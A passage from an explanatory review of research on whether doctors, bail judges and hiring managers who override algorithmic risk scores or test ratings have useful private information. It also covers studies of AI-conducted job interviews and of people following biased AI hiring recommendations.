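The result also doesn't show that doctors should be free to override the score. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs counted for or against the doctors, because in the rest the two decisions or the two outcomes were the same. With enough cases, ExpertTest would also detect private information in the person from the earlier example, who based overrides on the clue only half the time and did worse than the score alone. Alur and colleagues describe the test as checking a necessary condition for complementarity.

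In a small study, failing to reject the null hypothesis is only weak evidence that the expert has no private information. In simulations with 200 cases, the expert had to rank about three-quarters of the pairs correctly, compared with half by guessing, before the test had an 80% chance of detecting private information. With 1,200 cases, about 60% was enough.

### Cases that an algorithm can't tell apart

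A hospital also needs to know for which patients the doctors' judgment adds something. Exact matching can't answer this well because most of the matched groups are too small. When 2,893 of the bleeding patients were sorted into groups with the same values for all nine inputs, they formed 669 groups, most with only a handful of patients.

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, form larger groups instead. They start with a class F of algorithms that the hospital could realistically use. A group S is indistinguishable, up to a small tolerance α, if every algorithm f in the class satisfies

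|Cov(f(X), Y | X in S)| ≤ α.

Covariance measures how closely two quantities rise and fall together. A small α means that no algorithm in the class can do much to separate the high-risk patients in the group from the low-risk ones. If the doctors' decisions still track the outcomes within the group, a simple formula based on those decisions can do better than any of the algorithms. It reduces the squared error by at least

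4 × Cov(Y, Ŷ)² − 2α.

Suppose 50 of the 100 patients in a group have bad outcomes, and doctors admit 60 patients, including 40 of those 50. The covariance is 0.40 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.10. If α is close to zero, using the doctors' decisions reduces the squared error from 0.25 to 0.21 or lower.

For the bleeding patients, the class consisted of small decision trees, which sort patients using at most three successive questions about the nine inputs and the score. This produced seven groups, and the doctors' decisions still carried information within them. But on 724 patients held back for testing, using the doctors' decisions in every group reduced the squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not a significant difference.

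Using doctors only where they add the most may work better. One policy let doctors decide for a single group of patients and automated the other 86% of decisions. It admitted 97.4% of patients with bad outcomes and cut unnecessary admissions from 77.0% to 53.6% of patients without bad outcomes. Alur and colleagues caution that guidelines call for catching at least 99% of bad outcomes, so this policy may not be safe enough.

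People can also outperform algorithms on cases the algorithms cannot tell apart, even without private information. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (Alur, Raghavan and Shah, 2024) compared radiologists with eight algorithms that look for a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. All eight algorithms gave a positive result for the same 148 of 500 patients. One radiologist correctly cleared 42.9% of the healthy patients in this group, while still identifying 84.0% of those with a collapsed lung. The radiologists saw only the X-ray, so they were reading the same image better than the algorithms. However, the correct answers came from the majority vote of five other radiologists, which may have favored the human readers if radiologists tend to share habits.

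Another experiment in the same paper gave people more information than the algorithms. People looked at photos of groups and guessed whether each group had solved an escape-room puzzle, while the algorithms received 33 features taken from each photo. The best-performing set of participants was right 67.3% of the time, compared with 72.2% for the best algorithm. The participants' guesses still helped predict the outcome within every subset of photos that the algorithm couldn't separate further, so they may have noticed something that the 33 features missed.

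### Measuring what the extra information is worth

Guo and colleagues' 2025 measure, agent-complementary information value, expresses the marginal value from the previous section as a payoff. It measures how much new information could improve the existing decisions of an agent, which can be a person, an algorithm or a team. When the agent is an algorithm and the new information is people's judgments, the measure is the average payoff to an ideal decision-maker who uses both the algorithm's output and the judgments, minus the average payoff to one who uses only the output.

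Guo and colleagues illustrate payoffs with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. A person loses 100 points for getting caught in the rain without one and 50 points for carrying one on a dry day. If the forecast is a 30% chance of rain every day, the best choice is to leave the umbrella at home, for an average loss of 30 points. But suppose the person notices dark clouds on one day in five, and the chance of rain is 70% on those days and 20% on the others. Taking the umbrella only on cloudy days reduces the average loss to 0.2 × 15 + 0.8 × 20 = 19 points, so the person's observation is worth 11 points a day.

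To estimate how much people's judgments add to an algorithm's output, researchers fit two models to real data, one that predicts the outcome from the output alone and one that also uses the judgments. They then choose the best action under each model and compare the payoffs. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose a similar check for private information, which tests whether adding people's decisions to all of the algorithm's inputs raises the best achievable payoff. With images or text, they first group similar cases to avoid overfitting, so some of the apparent private information could be detail that the grouping removed.

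The measure gives an upper limit on the improvement, and people may get much less. Guo and colleagues asked 421 people to estimate house prices and then revise their estimates after seeing an algorithm's prediction. Each person used one of two algorithms with nearly the same accuracy. One had more than twice as much complementary information, because it used two features that the researchers had made hard for participants to interpret. Yet it reduced people's average error by slightly more, 6.24 percentage points compared with 5.96. When the researchers also highlighted the features that gave the algorithm information people lacked, the reductions were 6.94 points with that algorithm and 5.31 with the other.

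## Do judges who override bail risk scores know something useful?

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant can go home before trial and on what conditions. One common condition is money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail. The decision depends largely on predicting whether the defendant will return to court and avoid committing new crimes. Many courts now give judges a risk score to help with this prediction, but judges can override it.

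A typical score uses age, current charges and criminal record. A judge may also know whether the defendant is homeless, has a drug problem or has a family to support, and in some courts can watch the defendant and hear from lawyers. Some of this information may predict what the defendant will do, but some, such as the defendant's appearance, may only distract the judge.

### A model of the judges' own decisions

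In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) compared New York City judges with a machine-learning algorithm, using data on arrests from November 2008 to November 2013, 758,027 of which led to a pretrial release decision. In one simulation, following the algorithm's ranking reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the algorithm could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

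The judges never saw this algorithm, so the simulation compares people alone with an algorithm alone. As the thousand-case example showed, a person can do worse than the algorithm in that comparison and still have useful information to add. Kleinberg and colleagues also ran a comparison that bears more directly on private information. They trained a second model to predict the judges' decisions from the recorded facts, then asked what would have happened if this "predicted judge" had made the decisions.

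The predicted judge, a model of how real judges usually decide, treats defendants with identical records identically. Real judges' decisions vary, partly because of private information and partly because of mood, fatigue or irrelevant details. If the private information helped more than the inconsistency hurt, the judges would do better than the model, but the model did better. Kleinberg and colleagues concluded that the judges' departures from their usual practice added more noise than signal.

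This finding is about the net effect of overrides, so the judges may still have had some useful information. Pooling their results can also hide a few judges whose overrides improved on the risk scores.

### Overrides in a mid-Atlantic city

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) studies judges who had a risk score and could override it. The data cover 37,855 cases that 62 bail judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020.

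The city's algorithm added up points for facts such as age, past convictions, pending charges and being on probation or parole. It then rated each defendant from 1 to 6 on the risk of missing court and, separately, on the risk of a new arrest. It recommended detention for anyone with a 6 on the new-arrest scale and release, often with regular check-ins, for everyone else.

Judges received a report with the algorithm's inputs, risk scores and recommendation. The report also contained facts the algorithm didn't use: race, gender, address, telephone number, a detailed description of the charges, and comments from a pretrial services officer. In one example, the defendant scored 4 for risk of a new arrest and 5 for risk of missing court, and the algorithm recommended release with in-person check-ins. But the report described the defendant as homeless and charged with endangering the welfare of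 children. The officer recommended a harsher decision, noting that the defendant posed a threat to other people, showed signs of mental illness, and was already on release for similar charges.

The judges generally made up their minds from this report before the hearing. Hearings took place by video and usually lasted less than five minutes. The judge typically asked no questions, and the prosecutor was almost never there. This helped the researchers, who could read the same reports, but it also means the study provides little evidence about judges who question defendants face to face.

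Judges overrode the algorithm in 18% of cases. For every 100 defendants, the override rates work out roughly as follows.

| Algorithm's recommendation | Judge released | Judge detained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 74 | 10 | 84 |
| Detain | 9 | 7 | 16 |
| Total | 83 | 17 | 100 |

The judges chose to detain about as many people as the algorithm would have, but only seven people were in both groups. In effect, the judges released nine defendants the algorithm would have detained and detained ten it would have released. These overrides helped only if the ten were more dangerous than the nine.

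Individual judges differed much more in how many people they released, from just above 70% to over 95%. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80% of defendants, the algorithm-only benchmark was the misconduct rate that would result from releasing the 80% with the lowest scores. Misconduct meant missing a required court date or being arrested again before the case ended. The measure is

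Δ = judge's misconduct rate − algorithm's misconduct rate at the same release rate,

with both rates calculated among released defendants. A judge who is stricter than the algorithm but agrees with its ranking has a Δ of zero. A negative Δ means that the judge's overrides improved the ranking, and a positive one means that they made it worse.

### Estimating what detained defendants would have done

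Because of selective labels, nobody knows how the ten detained defendants in the table would have behaved if released. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0%, if all of the detained defendants would have committed misconduct, to 98%, if none would have. That range is too wide to evaluate the judges.

Angelova and colleagues got much further by using how the court assigned cases. Judges worked rotating shifts, so people arrested at the same time and place were assigned to judges almost at random, and each judge faced a similar mix of defendants. If one judge had released everyone with a score below some cutoff, the misconduct rate among those defendants would have shown the average risk of all defendants below that cutoff, including the ones other judges detained.

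Few judges release everyone in a group, but many come close. The researchers plotted each judge's release rate for the group against the misconduct rate among the people that judge released, fitted a straight line, and extended it to a release rate of 100%. For all defendants, the line reached a misconduct rate of 14.7%. For the defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, it reached 13.8%, which is the algorithm's misconduct rate when it releases about 84% of defendants. Repeating the procedure at other score cutoffs gave a benchmark for every judge.

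The judges as a whole released 83% of defendants, and 15.9% of those committed misconduct. That rate is about two percentage points higher than the algorithm's, even in this rough comparison.

The method assumes that the line continues as expected past the most lenient judge. Angelova and colleagues also tried stopping the line at that judge and making worst-case and best-case assumptions about the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% in the main analysis, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on extending the line further.

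### Most judges made the score's ranking worse

After the researchers adjusted for differences between shifts, the judges' decisions led to a defendant misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points (about 15%) higher than the algorithm's at the same release rates. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% did worse than releasing the same share of defendants at random would have.

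Judges can do worse than random even when they have a useful risk score. If 14.7% of all defendants would commit misconduct, and 15.9% of the released ones did, then only about 9% of the detained ones would have. On these numbers, the people the judges detained were safer on average than the people they released.

But the 9% figure for detained defendants is very sensitive to error in the 14.7%, which has a standard error of one point. Adding that point raises the 9% to almost 15%, nearly the same as for released defendants. The estimate that 69% of judges do worse than random has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly all of them. The finding that most judges do worse than the algorithm is much more secure than the finding that most do worse than random.

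Angelova and colleagues point out that releasing everybody would have lowered the misconduct rate among released defendants from 15.9% to 14.7%. But the number who committed misconduct would have risen from about 13 to about 15 of every 100 defendants. The case for releasing more people depends on the money detained people lose, which the researchers estimate at about $58 million a year in earnings and government benefits.

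The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm, which is complementarity in the strict sense. The 10% figure is one of the study's less certain estimates. Its standard error is 6 points, so it can't by itself rule out a true share of zero.

There is better evidence that judges differ in skill. Judges who did well relative to the algorithm in the earlier half of their cases tended to do well in the later half, with a correlation of 0.64 after adjusting for statistical noise. Experience, gender, race, political party and having been a prosecutor didn't predict which judges did better. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but that could be chance, since the study covered 62 judges and tested eight characteristics separately.

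### Do the better judges use private information?

Angelova and colleagues call their evidence on this question suggestive, and it needs more caution than the main result. Estimates for individual judges were too noisy to identify the 10% directly, so they classified a judge as low-skill if there was at least a 90% probability that the judge did worse than the algorithm, and as high-skill otherwise. Some "high-skill" judges may therefore do worse than the algorithm. Still, the misconduct rate for the high-skill group as a whole was 1.5 points below the algorithm's, while the rate for the low-skill group was 3.5 points above it.

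The two groups used shared information in almost the same way. They overrode the algorithm about equally often and at similar scores. Both were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone on probation or parole than the score alone would suggest, and no other input showed a statistically significant difference between the groups either. The difference in their results therefore probably comes from something other than the recorded facts.

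The researchers then repeated Kleinberg and colleagues' test for each group. They trained one model to predict the high-skill judges' decisions from the algorithm's inputs and another to predict the low-skill judges' decisions. The two models performed almost identically, and both did slightly worse than the original score. The low-skill judges did worse than the model trained on their decisions, as the New York judges had. The high-skill judges did better than their model, so their departures from their usual practice reflected more useful information than noise.

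I would expect to see some of this pattern even if no judge had any private information.

The researchers sorted the judges by their results, so lucky judges were more likely to be placed in the high-skill group, and the same luck makes them look better than the model. The correlation between the two halves of the data makes it unlikely that luck explains the whole gap, but it may explain part of it.

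The reports give some idea of what the private information was. Low-skill judges were much less likely than high-skill ones to release people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither fact predicted misconduct very well. They were more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult and people with aggravating factors on their reports, both of which did predict misconduct. Adding these facts to the models of the judges moved the models for the two groups apart in the expected directions, but the changes were small and imprecise, so most of the difference between good and bad overrides remains unexplained.

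Of the 62 judges surveyed, 28 responded and rated how important 19 factors were in deciding whether to impose money bail. High-skill judges and the others gave similar weight to facts that the algorithm uses. High-skill judges were 16 percentage points more likely to give above-median weight to private facts such as mental health, substance abuse and financial resources. They were 19 percentage points less likely to give above-median weight to demographic facts, with race accounting for most of that difference. These differences are borderline statistically significant, and the judges' answers may not match how they actually decide.

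The low-skill judges also seem to have reacted to events unrelated to the defendant. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions after they heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime, such as homicide or rape, while on pretrial release. The judge hearing the case was usually not the one who had released that person, and such crimes are rare, so the judge could learn almost nothing from the case about the next defendant. Yet over the next four shifts, release rates for other defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points before returning to normal.

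The fall was 5.6 points among low-skill judges, while high-skill judges showed no detectable change. It mainly affected people whom the algorithm recommended releasing, and was 10 points for non-white defendants but less than one point for white defendants. Misconduct among released defendants hardly changed, though that estimate is imprecise. A vivid memory of someone else's crime adds noise to a judge's decision because it gives the judge no private information about the defendant.

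### Other explanations for the better judges

The high-skill judges may have changed defendants' behavior instead of predicting it better. They were 9 percentage points more likely than low-skill judges to order drug or alcohol conditions and 13 points more likely to order supervision, while low-skill judges were 10 points more likely to set money bail. If treatment or supervision prevents misconduct, a judge who orders it will have a lower misconduct rate even without predicting risk any better. Choosing the right condition still takes private information, because the algorithm has no information about a defendant's addiction. But that skill is different from ranking defendants by risk, and the comparison with the algorithm can't separate the two.

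A simple points score is also easier to beat than a good model. When Angelova and colleagues trained a machine-learning algorithm on the same inputs, the misconduct rate was 0.4 percentage points lower than under the score, and 95% of judges did worse than the algorithm, compared with 90% who did worse than the score. Even fewer judges might beat a model that also received the telephone numbers, detailed charges and officers' comments.

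New arrests are an imperfect measure of new crimes because they depend partly on where police patrol. A judge who correctly foresees a crime that police never solve gets no credit for it. But the results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, which don't have this problem.

Judges may also have goals other than minimizing misconduct. The law in this city left little room for that, because judges could consider facts about a defendant only as far as they bore on the risk of misconduct. But judges could still reasonably worry more about a violent crime than a missed hearing. When each type of misconduct was weighted by its estimated social cost, 91% of judges did worse than the algorithm. Judges were also compared with the algorithm within groups of similar defendants, so that a judge who is simply more lenient toward young defendants, for example, would not look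 bad for that reason. Whether the groups were defined by race, age, education or the seriousness of the charge, at least 74% of judges in every group did worse than the algorithm.

These checks make it unlikely that different goals explain the overall result, but they don't show that the city is typical. Judges elsewhere may have more time, better information or a less accurate risk score, and any of these would make their overrides more likely to improve on the score.

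### Mistakes that private information can't excuse

A defender of judges can always reply that the judges knew something the researchers didn't. Rambachan (2024), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, developed a test for whether any private information could justify a judge's decisions.

Suppose a judge releases some defendants with long records, and 40% of them miss court. The same judge jails some defendants with almost no record, and the outcomes of similar people before more lenient judges show that at most 20% of them would have missed court. If the judge predicted risk accurately and applied one cutoff, the average risk would be below the cutoff in the released group and above it in the jailed group. The cutoff would then have to be both at least 40% and at most 20%, which is impossible. So the judge must be mispredicting risk or applying more than one cutoff,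 regardless of what the judge learned in the courtroom.

In general, accurate prediction with a single cutoff requires

highest miss rate in any released group ≤ lowest miss rate in any jailed group.

Rambachan and Ludwig (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, applied the test to the 25 judges with the most cases in the New York data that Kleinberg and colleagues used. They allowed each judge different cutoffs for different kinds of defendants, for example by race and age. Even so, at least 20% of the judges made decisions that no private information could justify. These judges underreacted to risk, treating the safest and riskiest defendants as more alike than they were.

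The 20% figure is consistent with the 90% figure from the mid-Atlantic city. A judge passes Rambachan's test if useful private information could explain their decisions, whether or not they had any. A judge can therefore pass and still do much worse than an algorithm.

The largest violations all involved defendants in the bottom or top fifth of predicted risk. For defendants in the middle, every judge's decisions were consistent with accurate prediction. This fits the idea that private information can matter more when the recorded facts leave the outcome uncertain. A judge would have to learn something exceptional in court to justify jailing someone with a very low predicted risk, and judges who jail such defendants regularly are unlikely to learn such things that often.

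The test assumes that the researchers have listed every characteristic that affects a judge's cutoff. Suppose a judge hesitates to jail a single parent, whose childcare problems also make a missed hearing more likely. The data don't record family circumstances, so the judge's leniency could look like a bad prediction. Rambachan and Ludwig therefore describe their result as a joint test of the judges' predictions and of this assumption.

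Rambachan also simulated replacing the judges who failed the test with a statistical rule. The rule did better than the judges at many assumed levels of harm from jailing someone unnecessarily, but in a middle range it did no better or somewhat worse, judged by worst-case estimates. Replacing judges only where they made detectable mistakes was more promising, and it improved on their existing decisions.

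### Following a recommendation to avoid blame

Judges' agreement with an algorithm can be as hard to interpret as their overrides. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025) studies a policy change in Kentucky. Judges there could already see whether a defendant's predicted risk was low, moderate or high, and in June 2011 the state began recommending that they not set money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The state still calculated risk the same way, so the recommendation gave judges no new information about any defendant.

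Under the new policy, decisions not to set money bail rose by 50% for low-risk and moderate-risk cases, compared with high-risk cases that received no such recommendation. The policy also required judges to consider the risk levels, which some had been ignoring. After allowing for this, Albright attributes a 30% to 40% increase to the recommendation itself, for cases near the line between moderate and high risk. The recommendation should have made no difference if judges cared only about predictions.

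Albright's explanation is that a recommendation reduces the blame a judge faces for a mistake. A judge who releases someone who then commits a crime can point out that the release followed official advice. The data are consistent with this explanation, though they don't measure blame directly. If this explanation is right, some judges who know something useful will still follow the recommendation, because overriding it would put their reputation at risk. The number of overrides is then a poor guide to how much private information judges have. But fear of blame clearly doesn't prevent all overrides, since judges in the mid-Atlantic city released more than half of the defendants whom the algorithm recommended detaining.

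Judges also differ in how often they follow recommendations, and this can affect racial groups unequally. In an earlier version of the Kentucky paper, Albright (2023) found that white defendants were more likely to avoid money bail than Black defendants with the same risk score, and that the recommendations widened this gap. This could happen even if every judge treated both groups alike, as long as white defendants made up a larger share of the cases seen by judges who followed the recommendations more often.

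Judges in New York City were more likely to ignore a release recommendation when the defendant was Black, according to a Data Collaborative for Justice study reported in Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*. Determining whether the judges had relevant private information about those defendants requires data on outcomes as well as override rates. Angelova and colleagues had outcome data for the city they studied, where about a third of judges produced smaller racial gaps than the algorithm among defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to do better on racial fairness.

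## Do hiring managers who overrule tests pick better workers?

The bail judges in the mid-Atlantic city decided mostly from written reports and rarely asked questions. Hiring managers usually interview applicants, so they have a better chance of learning something that isn't in an algorithm's data. An applicant may explain why they left their last job, or sound bored by the one on offer. If an employer tells managers to hire strictly by a test score, it loses this private information, but it also avoids the managers' mistakes and prejudices.

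Hoffman, Kahn and Li studied this choice in *Discretion in Hiring* (2015; final version in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, 2018), using data from 15 firms that had introduced a test for a low-skilled service job. The exact job is confidential, but it is similar to data entry, test grading or call-center work. Applicants answered an online questionnaire about their technical skills, personality, reasoning and likely behavior at work. An algorithm compared their answers with those of earlier workers whose performance was known, and rated about 48% of applicants green (the best rating), 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers had this rating along with the résumé and interview. The firms encouraged them to consider the rating but let them hire whomever they preferred.

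The data cover about 266,000 hires. Of these, 91,319 came after the test was introduced, when 445 managers chose from about 403,000 applicants. The main outcome was how long workers stayed. Turnover is expensive in these jobs because new workers spend their first weeks in paid training and, among workers whose jobs had ended, half left within 99 days.

Locations adopted the test at different times, so the researchers could compare workers hired with and without it while adjusting for location, hiring date and local unemployment. Workers hired with the test stayed about 26% longer and were 7.5 percentage points more likely to stay at least a year. The test was useful to these firms, though firms that chose not to buy it might have gained less.

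### What counts as an exception

Hoffman and colleagues call an override an exception. A manager makes one by hiring a yellow applicant while a green one goes unhired, or a red applicant while a green or yellow one does. The exception rate for a group of applicants is

(yellows hired × greens unhired + reds hired × greens and yellows unhired) / largest possible value of this count.

Suppose five green, three yellow and two red applicants compete for two jobs. The manager hires one green applicant and then a yellow one who did well in the interview. Four greens remain unhired, so the yellow hire counts as four exceptions. The manager could have made at most 16, by hiring both reds ahead of eight better-rated people. The exception rate is 4/16, or 25%, close to the study's average of 22%.

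This exception could easily be a good decision. Among workers whose jobs had ended, greens had stayed 122 days on average and yellows 110. The interview only has to reveal something that shifts expected tenure by more than 12 days, and the standard deviation of tenure within each color is at least 120 days. The true gap between green and yellow applicants may be larger, because managers presumably hire the more promising yellows, but a moderately informative interview should still justify many exceptions.

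Nobody recorded what managers learned in their interviews, so the researchers compared managers with one another. In their model, a manager values an applicant at

(1 − k)a + kb.

Here *a* is the applicant's value to the firm, and *b* is anything else that attracts the manager, such as a shared hobby or a trait the manager wrongly thinks makes a good worker. The weight the manager gives *b* is *k*. The manager can't observe *a* directly, but gets a noisy signal of it from the interview.

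Managers make more exceptions when their signal is more precise, which leads to better hires, and when k is larger, which leads to worse ones. If k were zero for everyone, the managers who made the most exceptions would have the best information, and their workers should stay longest.

If their workers leave sooner instead, some exceptions must come from bias or mistakes. These managers may still have useful information, as in the thousand-case example, but make too many other exceptions on a hunch.

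### More exceptions, shorter tenure

Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, tenure was about 6% shorter for each standard deviation increase in the manager's exception rate. Hoffman and colleagues estimate that workers would stay about 15% longer at a firm whose managers were all at the 10th percentile for exceptions than at one whose managers were all at the 90th. Locations with more exceptions also gained less from the test. It lengthened tenure by about 26% at locations with an average exception rate, but by about 10% at locations with a rate one standard deviation above average.

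These figures don't show what would have happened with no exceptions, which is what the algorithm-only benchmark estimated for bail. A second comparison comes closer, using green applicants who were passed over for a yellow one but hired from the same applicant pool in a later month. The researchers compared how long the green and yellow workers stayed in the job. They did the same for red applicants hired ahead of green and yellow ones.

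| Comparison | Tenure advantage among all hired workers whose jobs had ended | Tenure advantage of passed-over applicants over exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Green over yellow | 11% | 4% |
| Green over red | 33% | 14% |
| Yellow over red | 20% | 12% |

The exceptions did worse in every row, although the 4% difference could be due to chance. The evidence against hiring reds is therefore much stronger than the evidence against hiring yellows.

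The gaps in the last column are also smaller than the ordinary gaps between colors in the middle column. If managers had chosen their exceptions at random, we might expect the two columns to be about the same. Managers may therefore have learned something useful in interviews, but not enough to make up for a lower rating. This evidence is only suggestive, because the middle column doesn't adjust for location or hiring date. The comparison also includes only the passed-over applicants who were eventually hired, since nobody knows how long the others would have stayed.

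Managers might have accepted shorter tenure in exchange for faster workers. For 62,427 workers at six of the firms, the data include output per hour, such as the number of calls handled. An increase of one standard deviation in exceptions was associated with 0.11 fewer units an hour, compared with an average of 8.4. That difference could be due to chance, but the estimate is precise enough to rule out all but a very small gain in speed. Output per hour doesn't measure other qualities a manager might reasonably want, such as accuracy.

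### How far the result can be trusted

The biggest weakness is that the data show hires but not job offers. A manager who offers jobs to every green applicant, gets turned down and then hires a yellow one appears to have made an exception. Where greens have better options elsewhere, workers may also quit sooner, so exceptions and early quitting could occur together without any bad judgment. The result held in groups with at least as many greens as hires, where managers were less likely to run out of greens, but some greens in those groups could still have refused offers.

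The firms also didn't assign applicants to managers at random. The bail study could rely on rotating shifts, while Hoffman and colleagues had to adjust for measurable differences, such as the number of applicants and the share rated green. Averaging over many months of hiring removes some of the effect of luck, but one manager's green applicants may still have been regularly weaker than another's.

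Managers may have had little to discover about applicants, because workers did a single repetitive task alone. Managers also generally didn't supervise the people they hired, so they had few chances to learn from their mistakes. Hoffman and colleagues caution that private information may be worth more in skilled jobs, and that taking away discretion could demoralize managers or hurt the ones who use it well.

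### When an algorithm scores the interview too

The test did not use the interview, but recording an interview is one of several ways to turn private information into an input for an algorithm. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same 1,019 recorded interviews. The applicants wanted jobs in the United States as programmers, web designers or content creators. Each answered five standard questions alone, on video or audio, with up to two minutes per answer.

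Four recruiters from an international firm watched or listened to the recordings. The AI tool received only transcripts, so the applicants' tone of voice and, on video, their facial expressions were private information for the recruiters. The recruiters and the tool used the same scoring guide. About a year later, the researchers looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn and found profiles for roughly 80%.

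The table shows the percentage-point change in the chance of each outcome when a score is one standard deviation higher. The last two columns come from a model that uses both scores at once.

| Outcome | AI score alone | Recruiter score alone | AI score, given recruiter's | Recruiter score, given AI's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New job or role | 7.2 | 3.9 | 6.8 | 0.9 |
| Found work, if unemployed | 7.9 | 1.2 | 8.8 | −2.0 |
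| Senior job title | 6.1 | −1.2 | 7.7 | −4.0 |

Avery and colleagues say the AI score was generally at least twice as predictive as the recruiters' score. The ratio is slightly below two for new jobs and much larger for the other outcomes. The last column estimates what the recruiters add to the AI score, which matters more for the question of private information. They added nothing measurable, even though they heard every applicant's voice. However, the estimate for new jobs is based on only 792 people and is compatible with a real contribution of up to about 5 points. Neither score predicted much, and even the AI score explained only about 2% of the variation in who found a new job.

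The AI tool was trained to score interviews using more than 125,000 that human experts had rated, so it is like the model of New York judges' decisions, which did better than the judges because it left out their inconsistency.

The recruiters' scores also varied in ways that had little to do with the applicants. Their average scores drifted over the working day, and scores given late in the day predicted new jobs less well than those given early. Recruiters also seemed to make up their minds after the first answer. Their ratings of the other four stayed close to their first rating, with correlations above 0.80, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the AI. Adding those later ratings barely improved predictions based on the first rating alone, while each extra AI rating helped.

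Getting a job elsewhere is an imperfect sign of how well someone would have done in the advertised one. The tool is also widely used, so some of the employers who later hired these applicants may have screened them with it. In that case, the AI score would predict who got hired partly because other employers relied on the same score.

A live interviewer might still learn things that nobody could get from these recordings, because the recruiters couldn't ask an applicant to explain a vague answer or follow up a surprising remark. The study invited 94 applicants to a live online interview, but the interviewer could only read out the same five questions, and the comparison of scores used only recorded interviews. The study is therefore strong evidence about how well people judge recordings, but very weak evidence about what they can learn from a good conversation.

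Using recorded interviews also changes who takes part. Only 40% of applicants completed a recorded interview, compared with 68% for a live interview and 85% of a group who just had to confirm their interest. Many of the most qualified applicants dropped out too.

### When an AI asks the questions

AI systems can now conduct job interviews as well. In an experiment reported in *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025), a recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants for entry-level customer-service jobs in the Philippines to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, reports that 67,056 applicants were randomized, 53,660 of them directly to a human or an AI. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and a standardized test.

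Applicants in the AI group were 12% more likely to get a job offer than those in the human group (9.73% versus 8.70%), and 17% more likely to start work and stay at least a month. Each offer therefore produced about 4% more workers who stayed that long. If recruiters had simply become more lenient, we would expect the extra hires to be weaker and each offer to produce fewer such workers. Jabarian and Henkel (2026) report in a revised version that the hired workers were also no less productive.

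In the human group, recruiters judged only interviews they had conducted themselves, so they could use everything they had noticed during the conversation. Recruiters in the AI group lacked that advantage and still did at least as well. But the AI asked different follow-up questions and covered more topics, so better interviewing may have outweighed any loss of private impressions. In Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?*, Jabarian attributes the result to AI drawing out more relevant information, and suggests that it currently suits high-volume, structured jobs best.

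Recruiters also relied less on interview scores and more on the language test when an AI had done the interview. Part of the improvement could therefore come from giving the test more weight, which would fit the results on exceptions. The experiment didn't include a group hired by a formula, so it can't show whether the recruiters' final decisions were better than using the scores alone.

*Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) isolated the value of the information more cleanly. In its first experiment, 1,108 applicants for four technical jobs completed a 30-to-40-minute AI interview. The researchers then randomly chose which applicants' interview reports recruiters would see. All recruiters had the résumé and a score for how well it matched the job. A hiring manager then interviewed each finalist without knowing which group the finalist came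 from.

Of the finalists chosen with the report, 46% passed that interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it. The difference of 17.5 percentage points has a large standard error, 8.5 points, because only 140 people reached the final stage. Each recruiter worked in only one group, so differences between recruiters could also explain some of the gap.

The recruiters who saw the report chose people with weaker résumé scores but better demonstrated skills. A second experiment, which made the AI interview part of the application for a junior engineering job, found that résumés were often unreliable. About 21% of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency. An independent developer who reviewed 60 transcripts agreed with 96% of the AI's skill classifications. Pass rates rose by a similar amount in this experiment, 20 points, but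 with only 70 finalists the result could be chance, and three-quarters of the invited applicants never completed the interview.

Aka and colleagues used past records from the same platform to build models that predicted who would pass the final interview. They measured how often each model ranked someone who passed above someone who failed. Adding information from the AI interview raised this figure from 62% to 79% for junior candidates and from 78% to 86% for others. New information seems to help more when the résumé is less informative, and that is also where a human interviewer would have the best chance of helping.

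These experiments show that an interview can contain valuable information missing from a résumé. But recruiters in the comparison group hadn't interviewed anyone, so the results don't show that an AI learns more than a person would in the same conversation. Passing an interview is also different from doing the job well. Two of the four researchers are affiliated with the company that runs the platform.

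### Following a biased recommendation

Employers often keep a person in charge partly to catch the algorithm's mistakes. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people do this, using 528 participants who chose applicants to interview in 1,526 simulated hiring decisions. For each decision, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three. The researchers had matched the competing work histories for quality and used names and memberships to signal race.

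Without AI recommendations, or with balanced ones, participants chose white and non-white applicants at similar rates. When a simulated AI favored one group, participants favored that group too, in up to 90% of cases. They followed the AI whether its bias matched common stereotypes or reversed them. In some conditions, the recommendations influenced even participants who thought they were poor or unimportant.

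The participants had no interview or other private information, and because the applicants were about equally qualified, following the AI didn't lead them to choose weaker candidates. Someone with a strong impression from an interview might resist a recommendation more, as the managers who made so many exceptions did. But an employer can't rely on a person who has only similar résumés to notice that a recommendation is biased.

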